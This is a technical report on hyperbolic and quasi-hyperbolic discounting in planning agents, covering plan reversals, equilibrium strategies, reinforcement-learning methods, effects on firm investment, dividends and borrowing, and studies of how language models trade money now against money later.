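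These equilibria have different values, and the agent's discount weights don't determine which one it follows. Lattimore and Hutter show the same problem with their two-step agent. The naive version earned zero because it always waited for the next reward in the series 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The sophisticated version has exactly two equilibrium plans. It can take the reward at odd steps, which yields 1/2, or at even steps, which yields 2/3. They suggest that the first self can select the better plan by waiting, since it moves first.

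Letting the first self pick whichever equilibrium suits it is hard to accept as a general rule, because every self moves first in the game that remains. The second self can do the same and pick the equilibrium in which the third self collects 3/4. An agent that reselects at every step again postpones forever. Foresight prevents this only if all the selves expect the same schedule, and that expectation has to come from somewhere other than the discount function. Lattimore and Hutter remark that the choice between equilibria has received surprisingly little study, and they count this as a further reason to use time-consistent weights.

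### What foresight repairs and what it leaves lost

How much foresight helps depends on whether the project is worth doing immediately under the acting self's discount weights. The table varies the quarterly saving from the rewiring and keeps the cost at 100. An exponential agent would invest immediately in every row.

| Saving per quarter | Value of investing now | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
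|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −14.3 | Never invests | Never invests |
| 3 | +2.9 | Never invests | Within 120 quarters |
| 5 | +71.5 | Never invests | Within 17 quarters |
| 10 | +243 | Never invests | Within 5 quarters |
| 20 | +586 | Never invests | Within 2 quarters |
| 50 | +1,615 | At once | At once |

For good projects, foresight prevents nearly all of the loss from plan reversals. With a saving of 20, the worst equilibrium delays the work by two quarters and loses about 4% of the project's value under exponential discounting. For marginal projects, the limit on delay can reach 120 quarters (30 years), which is too long to matter much. Below a saving of about 2.9, foresight doesn't help, because each self would rather the project never be done than pay for it.

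Foresight alone does not get the firm the equipment upgrade discussed earlier, because the agent will value the upgrade at −19.3 when it has to pay for it. An agent that foresees this skips the survey, which saves the firm 5. To get the upgrade, the agent would need some way to commit itself in advance to paying for it.

Lattimore and Hutter give a small example in which foresight recovers most of the value lost to a plan reversal. An agent can take a reward of 4 at the first step and stop, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at the second step and nothing at the third, or 1 at the second and 3 at the third. At the first step, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2; at the second step, it weights rewards at the second and third steps by 3 and 1. The naive agent continues because it expects to follow the patient route, worth 9 by its original weights, but at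 the second step it takes the 3 and ends with a total worth 5 by those weights. The sophisticated agent predicts this reversal and takes the 4 at the first step, worth 8.

If the tempting reward of 3 shrinks to 1, the second self chooses the patient route, so the first self can safely go on and get 9. The agent becomes more willing to go on because a reward on that route has fallen. No agent that maximises a single weighted sum could respond this way, and Lattimore and Hutter use the contrast to prove that equilibrium behaviour is not always the same as maximisation under some other set of weights. A designer therefore cannot, in general, make an ordinary maximiser sophisticated by adjusting its discount curve, and has to change the planning procedure instead.

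Foresight can also make the outcome worse. Suppose the firm owns a patent that it must sell by quarter 3, and the price rises from 100 in quarter 0 to 130, 169 and then 220. In quarter 2 the quasi-hyperbolic agent will sell for 169, since it values the next quarter's 220 at only 151. In quarter 1 a sophisticated agent would foresee this, value the coming 169 at 116, and sell for 130. In quarter 0 it foresees that sale too, values the 130 at 89, and sells immediately for 100. The naive agent keeps expecting to wait for 220, but sells in quarter 2 for 169. By the weights of quarter 0, that 169 is worth 114, compared with the sophisticated agent's 100.

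The patent and rewiring cases have different outcomes because an agent that foresees its own reversals no longer expects to be patient later. This pushes it to act before the delay grows when the cost comes first, and to take the payoff before a later self does when the payoff comes first.

### How accurate the foresight has to be

The sophisticated agent must know its weights at every future date, and a modest error can undo the benefit of foreseeing its reversals. Suppose the agent's present bias is always $\beta = 0.7$, but it believes that its later selves will have $\beta = 0.75$. Those selves would tolerate only one quarter's delay on the rewiring, so the agent expects them to invest in every second quarter. In any given quarter, it therefore expects the work to happen within two quarters. It prefers that to paying now, so it waits. Its next self reasons the same way, and as long as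 the mistaken belief persists, the agent keeps postponing the work, like the naive agent.

The critical belief is about 0.742. An agent whose true figure is 0.7 will delay this project endlessly if it believes the figure is between 0.742 and 1. An agent that kept a record of its postponements could notice the error and correct it, but only if it treated its past behaviour as evidence about what it would do next.

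### Learning a hyperbolic value from exponential ones

The theory above assumes that the agent knows its environment and can calculate, but reinforcement learning programs have to estimate values from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action in each situation. After every action, it moves that action's estimate towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the best action in the next situation.

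In 2019 Fedus and colleagues built their hyperbolic agent on this method, in four steps:

1. Choose a limited set of discount factors $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$, with more of them close to 1.
2. Train one neural network with a shared description of the situation and a separate output, or head, for each factor. Each head estimates the value of every action under its own exponential weights.
3. Add up the heads' estimates, using the width of the gap between neighbouring factors and a weight $w$:

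$$Q_{\text{hyp}}(s,a) \approx \sum_i (\gamma_{i+1}-\gamma_i)\, w(\gamma_i)\, Q_{\gamma_i}(s,a), \qquad w(\gamma) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\gamma^{1/\kappa - 1}$$

4. Take the action with the highest total, and repeat with the same weights at the next step.

Here $s$ is the situation and $a$ is the action. With $\kappa = 0.25$ the weight is $4\gamma^3$, so heads with higher $\gamma$ get more weight. Because the weights in step 4 never change, the agent applies the same hyperbolic discounting again at every decision.

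Whether such an agent anticipates its later choices depends on how it trains the heads in step 2. Fedus and colleagues describe learning the separate values with standard Q-learning, which trains each head as if the agent will next take the action that head rates best. On that description, each head forecasts a future in which the agent chooses using that head's discount factor alone. The agent actually chooses using the combined total, so all of these forecasts may be wrong. The agent is therefore not sophisticated, but it also does not quite match the textbook naive agent, which imagines a single future plan.

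In the licence sale example, the hyperbolic agent at quarter 0 values selling in quarter 8 at 33.3 and selling in quarter 10 at 37.1. If we choose the best date separately for each exponential curve, it is quarter 8 for the curves with higher discount rates and quarter 10 for those with lower rates. The average of the resulting values is 38.1, which is more than either sale is worth because it counts the same licence as sold on two different dates.

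Fedus and colleagues' mathematics holds if every head evaluates the same policy. A program could ensure this by training all the heads on the next action that the combined total would select. The agent would then be forecasting its own behaviour. If its learning converged on accurate estimates, each self would choose the best action given what the later selves do, which is an equilibrium plan.

Their experiments did not test foresight. In the simple test world, path $i$ had length $i^2$ and paid a reward of $i$, so longer paths paid more but carried greater risk. An exponential agent tuned to $\gamma = 0.975$ picked the correct path, although its value estimates were less accurate than the hyperbolic agent's. When the researchers drew the hazard from a uniform distribution, which did not match the hyperbolic agent's assumption, that agent's advantage shrank: its mean squared error was 0.235,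 against 0.266 for the exponential agent.

They then tested the method on 19 Atari games, a standard test for learning programs, with three training runs per game. The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong program of the time, on 14 of them. A control agent that learned all the exponential values but acted on a single discount factor did about as well. Learning about several horizons at once evidently helped the network, but acting on the hyperbolic total made no significant difference.

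### Searching for an equilibrium directly

In the rewiring project, a learning method that looks for equilibrium plans can fail to settle on one. Suppose the agent must follow the same rule in every quarter. If the rule is "invest", any self does better by waiting one quarter and letting the next self invest. If the rule is "wait", any self does better by investing. Neither rule is an equilibrium, so a program that repeatedly replaces its rule with the best response to it will alternate between the two forever.

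A randomized rule does work. If every self invests with a probability of about 40%, waiting and investing are both worth exactly 586, so no self gains by changing. The expected delay is then about one and a half quarters. This is consistent with the existence theorem, which allows the rule to depend on the date, as in the schedule of investing every third quarter.

Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, build such randomness into the search. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model in which each action yields a reward and moves the agent to a new state with known probabilities.) They add a bonus to the objective, weighted by $\lambda$, for spreading probability over several actions. The bonus makes each self's choice probabilities change smoothly as its forecast of later selves changes, whereas a strict maximiser would flip from one action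 to another. They prove that an equilibrium exists with the bonus, and that some sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original problem as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. Their proof covers infinitely many states and unbounded rewards.

They also analyse a way of computing the answer, called policy iteration. It starts with a guess about how all the selves behave, works out what each action is worth if the guess is right, updates every self's choice probabilities, and repeats. With sufficiently strong discounting, the procedure converges exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium of the problem with the bonus. After $n$ rounds, the most that any self could gain by departing in the original problem is bounded, up to a scaling that depends on the state, by

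$$C\left[\lambda\,(1+|\ln\lambda|) + q^{\,n-1} E\right]$$

where $C$ is a constant, $E$ is the error in the starting guess and $q$ is proportional to $1/\lambda$. The first term is the distortion from the bonus, so a small $\lambda$ seems attractive. But a small $\lambda$ raises $q$, and once $q$ reaches 1 the bound no longer shrinks with further rounds.

Policy iteration can fail to converge when discounting is weak. Cao and Wang construct a two-state example in which the problem has a single equilibrium when the bonus is included, yet policy iteration settles into a cycle between two other policies. Business planning tends to involve weak discounting. At $\delta = 0.98$, the rewiring project already produces a two-round cycle when the selves respond without randomising, so a designer could not assume that such a search would finish.

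### Weights that follow the clock

The alternative is to remove the conflict between selves, so that the agent has no reversals to foresee. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) do this by fixing the discount weights at the start of each episode (one run of the task) and giving the agent a clock. They object that the objective of Fedus and colleagues' agent resets at every step, so the agent's behaviour may not be optimal for any fixed objective.

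Their agent has calendar-dated weights, and it estimates a separate value for each time step:

$$Q_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + \frac{D(t+1)}{D(t)}\,\max_{a'} Q_{t+1}(s',a')$$

The ratio $D(t+1)/D(t)$ replaces the constant $\gamma$. In the version with many exponential heads, each head's share changes during the episode. If the earlier pair of curves, with yearly factors of 0.5 and 0.9, start with equal shares, the 0.9 curve has 95% of the total after five years. An agent that re-applied the average would still give them equal shares.

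"Time-consistent" in this work therefore means that the agent keeps to the weights of its first self, not that it predicts and accommodates later selves with different weights. Cao and Wang make the same distinction, noting that earlier learning methods for non-exponential discounting mainly compute the plan that the first self would want to commit to.

On long tasks, the method loses the usual guarantee that errors shrink with each round of learning, because the ratio $D(t+1)/D(t)$ climbs towards 1 under hyperbolic discounting. The researchers either assume a known final date or cap the ratio. With $\kappa = 0.25$ and a cap of 0.98, an agent would discount hyperbolically for 45 quarters and exponentially after that. The cap would also make the value of a perpetual profit finite.

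Moghimi and colleagues compared their agent with four others on 50 Atari games, again with three training runs per game. They used ten discount factors, a hyperbolic coefficient of 0.05 per step and 10 million steps of training. They left out several especially hard games.

| Comparison agent | Games in which the clock-based agent scored higher | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Re-applied hyperbola, as in Fedus and colleagues | 39 | 18.1% |
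| Re-applied hyperbola, with the time step as an input | 33 | 8.0% |
| Many horizons learned, acts on the longest | 36 | 17.0% |
| Single exponential factor of 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% |

The second row is the most informative because both of its agents receive the time step as an input. It suggests that a good part of the 18.1% came from that input. Neither exponential agent received it, so their rows mix the effect of the discount curve with the effect of the time input.

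The remaining gap in scores may be due as much to patience as to consistency. The scores appear to be plain game returns, not hyperbolically discounted ones, so a more patient agent should tend to do better. Under the exact hyperbolic curve, the agent that re-applies the curve at each step always gives the next step 0.95 times the current step's weight. The clock-based agent starts at the same ratio but becomes more patient, passing 0.99 after about 80 steps. A fairer test of consistency would score both agents using the discount weights they shared at the start.

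The consistent, clock-based agent may also have beaten an agent that was closer to sophisticated than naive. The published procedure trains all the heads on the next action that the combined total selects. If the re-applied version keeps that feature and only holds the shares fixed, it forecasts its own later choices, as a sophisticated agent does.

Moghimi and colleagues' second experiment is closer to a firm's decisions. An investor starts with 100 and picks one of 15 portfolios of stocks and bonds each period. Halfway through, it may spend 100 on an early goal, and at the end it may spend 150 on a late goal worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, hyperbolic agents with a coefficient of 0.05 bought the early goal in 44% of simulated runs, compared with 28% for exponential agents with a discount factor of 0.99 and 23% for agents that did not discount. Each figure is an average over three trained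 agents, with 10,000 runs each.

The agent kept its weights fixed from period 0, so its preferences never reversed, although the researchers describe the result as preference reversal. Between periods 15 and 30, its hyperbolic weight falls by 30%, while the exponential weight falls by 14%, and this greater impatience is enough to explain the result. To find a reversal, the researchers would have to restart an agent's discount curve at period 15 and compare its choice with the plan it made at period 0. The restarted curve would give the late goal only 0.57 of the early goal's weight, down from 0.70 in the original plan.

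## Effects on a firm's investment, payouts and borrowing

The projects in the examples so far had known costs and returns. Most real investments have uncertain returns, and a firm that can't recover its investment has a reason to wait and see how the market develops. Several economic models have a present-biased decision-maker running such a firm. In some, the firm invests earlier than an ordinary profit-maximiser would, and in others it invests later. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the models count as an investment and which exponential discounter they use for comparison.

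### Timing a one-off investment

Grenadier and Wang (2007) consider an entrepreneur who can pay a fixed cost once, at any time, for a project whose value rises and falls at random. The entrepreneur invests when the value reaches a threshold, so a higher threshold means later investment.

They adapt quasi-hyperbolic discounting to continuous time by letting the present last for a random period. Profit that arrives before the present ends gets the ordinary exponential weight, and $\beta$ multiplies the weight of everything after that. If the present lasts $1/\lambda$ quarters on average, the expected weight of profit $t$ quarters away is

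$$h(t) = \beta e^{-rt} + (1-\beta)\,e^{-(r+\lambda)t}$$

Here $r$ is the long-run discount rate, about 2% a quarter when $\delta$ is 0.98. The curve is again an average of exponentials, but of only two, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

Wei (2016), in *Weighted Discounting, Time Inconsistent Stopping and Their Applications*, solves the investment problem for any discount function that is an average of exponentials. The agent is sophisticated, so each self takes the threshold $x^*$ of its later selves as given. At a project value $x$ below the threshold, an exponential investor with discount rate $\rho$ would value this policy at

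$$\left(\frac{x}{x^*}\right)^{\mu(\rho)} (x^* - I), \qquad \mu(\rho) = \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\tfrac14 + \frac{2\rho}{\sigma^2}}$$

where $I$ is the cost and $\sigma$ is the volatility of the project's value, which has no upward or downward trend in this version. The agent's own valuation is the average of these values over the rates in its discount function. In equilibrium this average must meet the payoff from investing, $x - I$, without a kink at $x^*$. That condition gives

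$$x^* = \frac{A}{A-1}\, I$$

with $A$ the average of $\mu(\rho)$ over the same rates. A more impatient agent has a larger $A$ and so a lower threshold.

If a project costs 100, its value has a volatility of 10% a quarter and the present lasts ten quarters on average, an exponential agent with a 2% discount rate invests when the project is worth 164. The sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent invests at 141. A naive agent invests at 143, because it expects its later selves to wait until the project is worth 164 and so slightly overestimates the value of waiting. As with the patent in the previous section, an agent that foresees its own impatience takes a lump sum sooner.

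*Weighted discounting* (Ebert, Wei and Zhou, 2020) finds that more present-biased preferences delay investment, and finds the same for groups whose members disagree about the discount rate. This sounds like the opposite of Grenadier and Wang's conclusion, but the two studies agree on what the agent does. The payoff is a lump sum in both, and Wei's formula gives Grenadier and Wang's threshold when he applies it to their discount function. The conclusions differ because the studies make different comparisons.

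Grenadier and Wang compare it with an exponential agent that uses the long-run rate of 2%. In Wei's version of the result, the comparison holds the average of the rates in the discount function fixed. That average is also the agent's current rate, the rate at which its weights start to fall at a delay of zero:

$$r + (1-\beta)\lambda = 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.05$$

An exponential agent invests at 164 with a 2% rate and at 137 with a 5% rate. The quasi-hyperbolic agent invests at 141, which is earlier than the first and later than the second. Wei proves that if one discount function gives at least as much weight as another at every delay, it leads to a threshold at least as high. This explains both comparisons, because the quasi-hyperbolic curve lies below the 2% exponential curve and above the 5% one at every delay.

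### Adding capacity

*Irreversible investment under weighted discounting* (Wei and Wei, 2024) studies a monopolist that can add capacity at any time, at a cost of $K$ per unit, but can never get rid of it. Demand fluctuates randomly, and the price falls as output grows. In equilibrium, the firm expands whenever demand reaches a threshold that rises with capacity.

The rule is easier to read for one extra unit of capacity. The firm adds the unit once the extra profit it would bring reaches $\iota K$ a quarter, where

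$$\iota = \frac{\text{average of } \mu(\rho)}{\text{average of } (\mu(\rho)-1)/\rho}$$

and both averages run over the rates in the discount function. With the same parameters as before and a cost of 100 per unit, the two kinds of investment compare as follows.

| Decision-maker | Lump sum: invests when the project is worth | Capacity: invests when extra quarterly profit reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 2% a quarter | 164 | 3.3 |
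| Quasi-hyperbolic, sophisticated | 141 | 5.2 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, naive | 143 | 6.2 |
| Exponential, 5% a quarter | 137 | 6.9 |

When investing in capacity, the quasi-hyperbolic agent acts later than the 2% agent and earlier than the 5% agent, the reverse of the lump-sum results. Wei and Wei prove that the sophisticated agent's boundary lies between those of the two exponential agents whenever their formula gives an equilibrium. Grenadier and Wang had also found that the effect of present bias on timing depends on whether the payoff comes all at once or as a stream, and on whether the entrepreneur is naive.

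This happens because heavier weights on later profit affect the two kinds of investment differently. When the payoff is a lump sum, they reduce the value lost by waiting for a larger one, so the agent waits longer. Capacity costs money now and earns it back over many later quarters, so heavier weights make each unit more attractive and the agent buys sooner. In both columns, the naive agent waits longer than the other quasi-hyperbolic type. With capacity, this is ordinary procrastination, as in the rewiring project.

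The contrast is starkest for the hyperbolic family

$$h(t) = (1+\alpha t)^{-\rho_0/\alpha}$$

which starts at a discount rate of $\rho_0$ and becomes patient faster when $\alpha$ is larger. (Setting both $\alpha$ and $\rho_0$ to $\kappa$ gives the hyperbola used in earlier examples.) Wei shows that a larger $\alpha$ raises the lump-sum threshold. Wei and Wei show that it lowers the capacity boundary. They first multiply the curve by a further exponential factor, which keeps the value of a permanent profit stream finite.

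Wei and Wei reconcile the results in terms of risk. An agent that waits for a larger lump sum gives up a certain payoff for an uncertain one, and an agent that expands early accepts a certain cost for uncertain profits. In both models, then, an agent whose impatience declines faster takes more risk. This explanation unifies the theorems, but a firm's owners would probably care more about whether their plant gets built.

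They also argue that the current rate is the right benchmark, because the long-run rate already includes the full effect of declining impatience. That makes sense if the aim is to isolate the effect of the curve's shape. But someone deciding whether to give an AI agent a present-biased objective would want to know how its decisions differ from those of a profit-maximiser that uses the market interest rate. If the market rate is 2% a quarter, the first row of the table applies, and the quasi-hyperbolic agent cashes in a project too early and builds capacity too slowly.

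### When the threshold formula fails

The table uses a present of ten quarters because the capacity formula fails for much shorter ones. With a present that lasts one quarter on average, the agent should expand, according to the formula, when the extra profit reaches 10.7 a quarter. But its current discount rate is then 32% a quarter, so delaying a payment of 100 is worth 32 a quarter to it, three times the profit it would lose. If it expects its next self to expand at once, it would rather wait for that self to pay.

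Wei and Wei give the exact condition for the formula to work, which is equivalent to $\iota$ being at least as large as the current discount rate. With these parameters, the condition fails once the present lasts less than about nine quarters. They warn that other work on time-inconsistent investment often skips this check. In a closely related stopping problem, Wei proves that when the condition fails, the standard equilibrium equations have no proper solution.

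The same difficulty arose with the rewiring project. If the agent counts only the current quarter as the present, the firm is well within the range where the capacity formula fails, so the 5.2 in the table indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. The lump-sum formula still works with a one-quarter present and gives a threshold of 119, further below the exponential agent's 164.

### Dividends and cash reserves

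Yan, Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, study dividends and capital injections in a firm that spends steadily and earns money at irregular intervals, like a company that relies on occasional inventions. The firm may pay dividends from its cash reserve at any time. If the reserve runs out, the owners must put money in, and each unit they supply costs them $\phi > 1$ because raising capital is expensive. The firm maximises expected discounted dividends minus the cost of these injections. As in Grenadier and Wang, the present lasts for a random length of time.

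Each self is sophisticated and controls payouts only during its own present. The model has an equilibrium in which the firm pays out any cash above an upper barrier and raises capital at a lower one. Present bias lowers the upper barrier, so dividends start sooner and the firm keeps a smaller reserve.

A two-quarter example shows why. Suppose the firm has 100 in spare cash and a 25% chance of losing 100 next quarter. If the loss occurs and the firm has no reserve, the owners must pay 120 to cover it. If the firm holds the 100, that cash covers the loss, or goes to the owners next quarter if there is no loss.

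| Discounting | Pay out 100 now | Hold it for a quarter | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 70.6 | 73.5 | Hold |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, deciding now | 79.4 | 51.5 | Pay out |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, planning one quarter ahead | 48.4 | 50.4 | Hold |

The quasi-hyperbolic agent plans to keep a reserve, but pays it out when the quarter arrives. It would do so even if the loss were certain, because at that point it discounts a payment of 120 due the following quarter to only 82.

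Yan and colleagues also report that present bias lowers firm value, and that stronger bias lowers it further. If value means dividends discounted at the long-run exponential rate, this result is inevitable, because the exponential firm already chooses the policy that maximises that value. The mechanism is more informative. Owners get their money earlier but face more frequent calls for expensive capital. The finding that dividends start sooner also depends on using the long-run rate as the benchmark, since an exponential firm that discounted at the higher current rate would want to pay out early too.

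### Borrowing to the limit

An agent that can borrow can pay its owners more than the firm has earned. Suppose it can take 100 now and repay 102 next quarter. The quasi-hyperbolic agent values the loan at

$$100 - 0.7 \times 0.98 \times 102 = +30.0$$

From one quarter earlier, both amounts lie in the future and the same loan is worth

$$0.7\,(0.98 \times 100 - 0.98^2 \times 102) = +0.03$$

which is practically nothing. If the lender asks for 103, the planned loan is worth −0.6, so the agent intends not to borrow. When the quarter comes, the loan is worth +29.3 and the agent takes it. It will reverse its plan in this way at any interest rate between about 2% and 46% a quarter.

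Suppose the firm has a credit line of 1,000 at 3% a quarter. A naive agent draws the full amount, pays it to the owners and plans to repay next quarter. When repayment is due, it instead pays 30 in interest and renews the loan, because this scores 293 higher on its objective than repaying would. It makes the same choice every quarter, always planning to repay in the next. If the bank raises the limit, the agent borrows up to the new limit. Under exponential discounting, the owners receive 1,000 and pay interest with a present value of 1,470, a loss of 470.

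Foresight helps very little here. Repaying 100 of debt at 3% saves 3 a quarter from then on, which makes it the same problem as the rewiring project with a saving of 3, where the sophisticated agent might delay for up to 120 quarters. Below an interest rate of about 2.9%, even a sophisticated agent never repays. At 2%, though, the permanent debt costs the owners nothing under exponential weights, because the interest on 1,000 of debt has a present value of only 980. The owners' loss depends on how far the borrowing rate exceeds their own discount rate.

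### If the agent can borrow freely

Borrowing is also the strongest reason to doubt that the project reversals described earlier would occur. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent that can borrow and lend freely will trade money at the market rate. If so, it has no reason to turn down a project that is profitable at that rate, because it can take the project, borrow against the return and have the money now.

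In quarter 1 of the equipment upgrade, the agent had to pay 100 for a return of 120 two quarters later, and cancelled because it valued the project at −19.3. At 2% a quarter, it can borrow

$$\frac{120}{1.02^2} = 115.3$$

against the 120. It pays the 100, keeps 15.3 now and uses the return to clear the loan. Every entry in its profit stream is then zero except for a gain of 15.3 this quarter, which any discount function counts as an improvement. So the agent goes ahead.

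The same move removes the other reversals too.

| Project | Quasi-hyperbolic agent without credit | With unlimited credit at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, in quarter 8 | Sells for 100 | Waits for the 130 and borrows 125 against it |
| Rewiring that saves 20 a quarter | Naive agent postpones forever | Invests now, for a net 900 in cash today |
| Patent, in quarter 2 | Sells for 169 | Waits for the 220 and borrows 216 against it |

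In the rewiring case, starting a quarter later would be worth only 882 in today's cash, so the agent no longer gains by waiting. The thresholds for uncertain projects should change as well. If investors who discount at 2% would buy the project or lend against its full market value, the agent does best to maximise that value by waiting for 164 in the lump-sum case and adding capacity at 3.3.

Present bias would still affect the firm's debt and payouts. A steady profit of 1 per quarter, starting next quarter, is worth 34.3 to the quasi-hyperbolic agent if the firm keeps it, but lenders would advance 50 against it. The agent would therefore borrow against all of the firm's future profit and pay the cash to the owners. In a perfect capital market this would not harm the owners, since they could deposit the 50 at 2% a quarter and recreate the lost stream.

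### Where the capital-market argument stops working

Real firms face borrowing limits, and an agent's designers may not let it borrow at all. For the upgrade, each unit the agent can borrow against the return raises its quarter-1 valuation by 0.30. A loan of about 64 would raise that valuation from −19.3 to zero, so the agent doesn't need to borrow the full cost, but a loan for only half the cost would not prevent the cancellation.

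The 64 also has to be credit that the firm gets only if it does the project. If the agent could borrow the same amount anyway, it would take the loan, pay out the cash and still cancel the upgrade. A present-biased agent also tends to use up whatever general credit it has, so a firm might begin with enough spare credit to rule out reversals and lose that protection within a quarter or two.

Expensive credit prevents some of the reversals. An agent that borrows at 5% a quarter will go ahead with the upgrade if it returns at least 110, because it can then borrow the full cost. The reversal band shrinks from 104–149 without credit to 104–110. The gap between the borrowing rate and the owners' discount rate determines how much of the band remains.

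The argument also depends on the objective counting cash. A loan increases the cash a firm can pay out, but not its reported profit. Suppose the objective counts reported profit, and the firm records the full 100 as an expense in the quarter it spends it, as firms generally do with staff training, advertising and much research. The agent then values the project at −19.3 however much it can borrow, and interest on a loan would lower that value further. Even in a perfect capital market, it plans the spending and then cancels it.

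Reported profit spreads the cost of machinery over several years but usually deducts training and research costs at once, so an agent with a reported-profit target would cut training and research before equipment. It could avoid the cut if it could sell the right to the 120 in advance and book the gain immediately, but the returns on training staff are hard to sell.

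## Whether AI systems discount this way without being told to

The agents in the examples so far had a discount function written into their objective. Many real AI agents run on large language models, and their operators tell them in plain words to make a profit without saying how to weigh earlier profit against later profit. These agents still have to choose between the two, so their choices imply some weighting. Researchers have tried to measure it, mostly by asking models to choose between hypothetical sums.

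### Choices between money now and money later

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 due in 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as highly as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000 for a delay of 12 months, for example, the model gave money a year away a weight of 0.5. They then fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve to the weights. The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while the exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and the exponential curve fitted them worse.

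This is an early result, on models that developers have since replaced. The main analysis leaves out every model whose answers produced no consistent curve. Mazeika and colleagues infer from the hyperbolic fit that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but that weight depends on $\kappa$, not on the shape of the curve.

Studies disagree about how steeply models discount. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolas to choices over sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found discount rates three to eight times lower than people's, using a standard psychological questionnaire of 27 choices, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. The rates were five to eight times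 lower when models answered as themselves, and the threefold figure seems to come from a small model told to play a heroin patient.

They also tried a second method on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They varied the later reward in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model switched between the two. This method reversed the comparison with people. The last column of the table shows, for each daily rate, the sum due in 91 days that would be worth 100 today.

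| Respondent | Method | $\kappa$ per day | Worth 100 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini, Qwen3-8B | Questionnaire | 0.0016 | 115 |
| Qwen3-4B | Questionnaire | 0.0025 | 123 |
| Human comparison group | Questionnaire | 0.013 | 218 |
| Qwen3-4B | Switching point (median) | 0.018 | 264 |
| Qwen3-8B | Switching point (median) | 0.057 | 619 |

The Qwen3-8B median is based on only 8 of the 27 questions, because the search found no switching point in the rest. Even so, the model's measured impatience rises 35-fold when the method of asking changes, so it probably doesn't have a single discount rate.

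The questionnaire figures are low by human standards but high compared with a firm's borrowing costs. A firm that can borrow at 2% a quarter needs 102 next quarter to give up 100 today. For the most patient models in the table, the equivalent amount is 115. The $\kappa$ of 0.25 per quarter in this report's examples is about 0.0027 per day, slightly above the questionnaire figure for Qwen3-4B.

### How orderly the choices are

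Under any discount function, a longer wait requires more compensation. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested for this pattern in several small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, with delays of up to 180 days. Only Qwen3-8B showed it, and its trade-off between delay and compensation changed when the researchers switched its reasoning off. Qwen3-4B required less compensation as the delay grew, even when it reasoned before answering. The same model followed expected value almost exactly when it reasoned about simple gambles, so its failure with delays was not a general inability to handle money.

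Rios-Sialer and colleagues found similarly erratic individual answers, including two that fit no plausible discount curve. When asked to reason step by step, Qwen3-4B preferred $31 today to $620 in a week and mentioned immediate needs. Qwen3-8B, playing the heroin patient, chose to wait 117 days for $54 that it could have had at once.

They also gave 30 models 960 investment prompts each. Each prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and an amount from $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Many prompts set a deadline. When it was one, two or five years away, only the six-month option could pay in time, so the right answer did not depend on patience. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always or almost always picked it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the 4B model, picked the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because it chose whichever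 option came first. The original Qwen3-4B did worse, answering correctly 24% of the time.

These prompts test whether a model respects a deadline and reveal little about its discount curve. The prompts without a deadline reveal more. GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year payment in 62.5% of cases when it was $100,000 and in all cases when it was $300,000 or more. A hyperbolic agent with a $\kappa$ of 0.25 per quarter would also switch to the ten-year payment between those amounts, because it values the $20,000 at $13,300 today, the $100,000 at $9,100 and the $300,000 at $27,300. But an exponential agent that discounts at 25% a year would switch there too, so choices between a single pair of dates cannot distinguish the two curves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when it came second in the prompt and 17% of the time when it came first, which is hard to describe as a time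 preference.

Instructions can also change a model's apparent patience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the discount factors implied by their choices. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini shifted strongly in the instructed direction. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to think of the future, and grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial. The two responsive models favoured later payments when playing a finance minister and earlier ones in a disaster scenario. An operator who describes a business as struggling to survive might therefore unintentionally make its agent less patient.

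Most of this evidence comes from small or superseded models, and the largest recent models did much better on the deadline test. A current frontier model therefore may not discount as erratically as Qwen3-4B or in the same way as GPT-4o.

### Why a hyperbolic fit is not a plan reversal

Even if a new model gave orderly answers that a hyperbola fitted well, Mazeika and colleagues' experiment would not show whether the model reverses its plans. The fitted weights cause reversals only if the model restarts them at each decision, rather than attaching them to calendar dates. The experiment can't distinguish between the two because every choice in it has the same decision date.

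The fit doesn't establish the shape either, because Mazeika and colleagues compared only two one-parameter curves, the exponential and the hyperbola. If a quasi-hyperbolic agent with $\beta = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.98$ took the same test, a hyperbola would fit its answers better than an exponential curve would, because the hyperbola falls quickly at first and slowly afterwards. Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents reverse their plans at different times, so the distinction matters for predicting a reversal.

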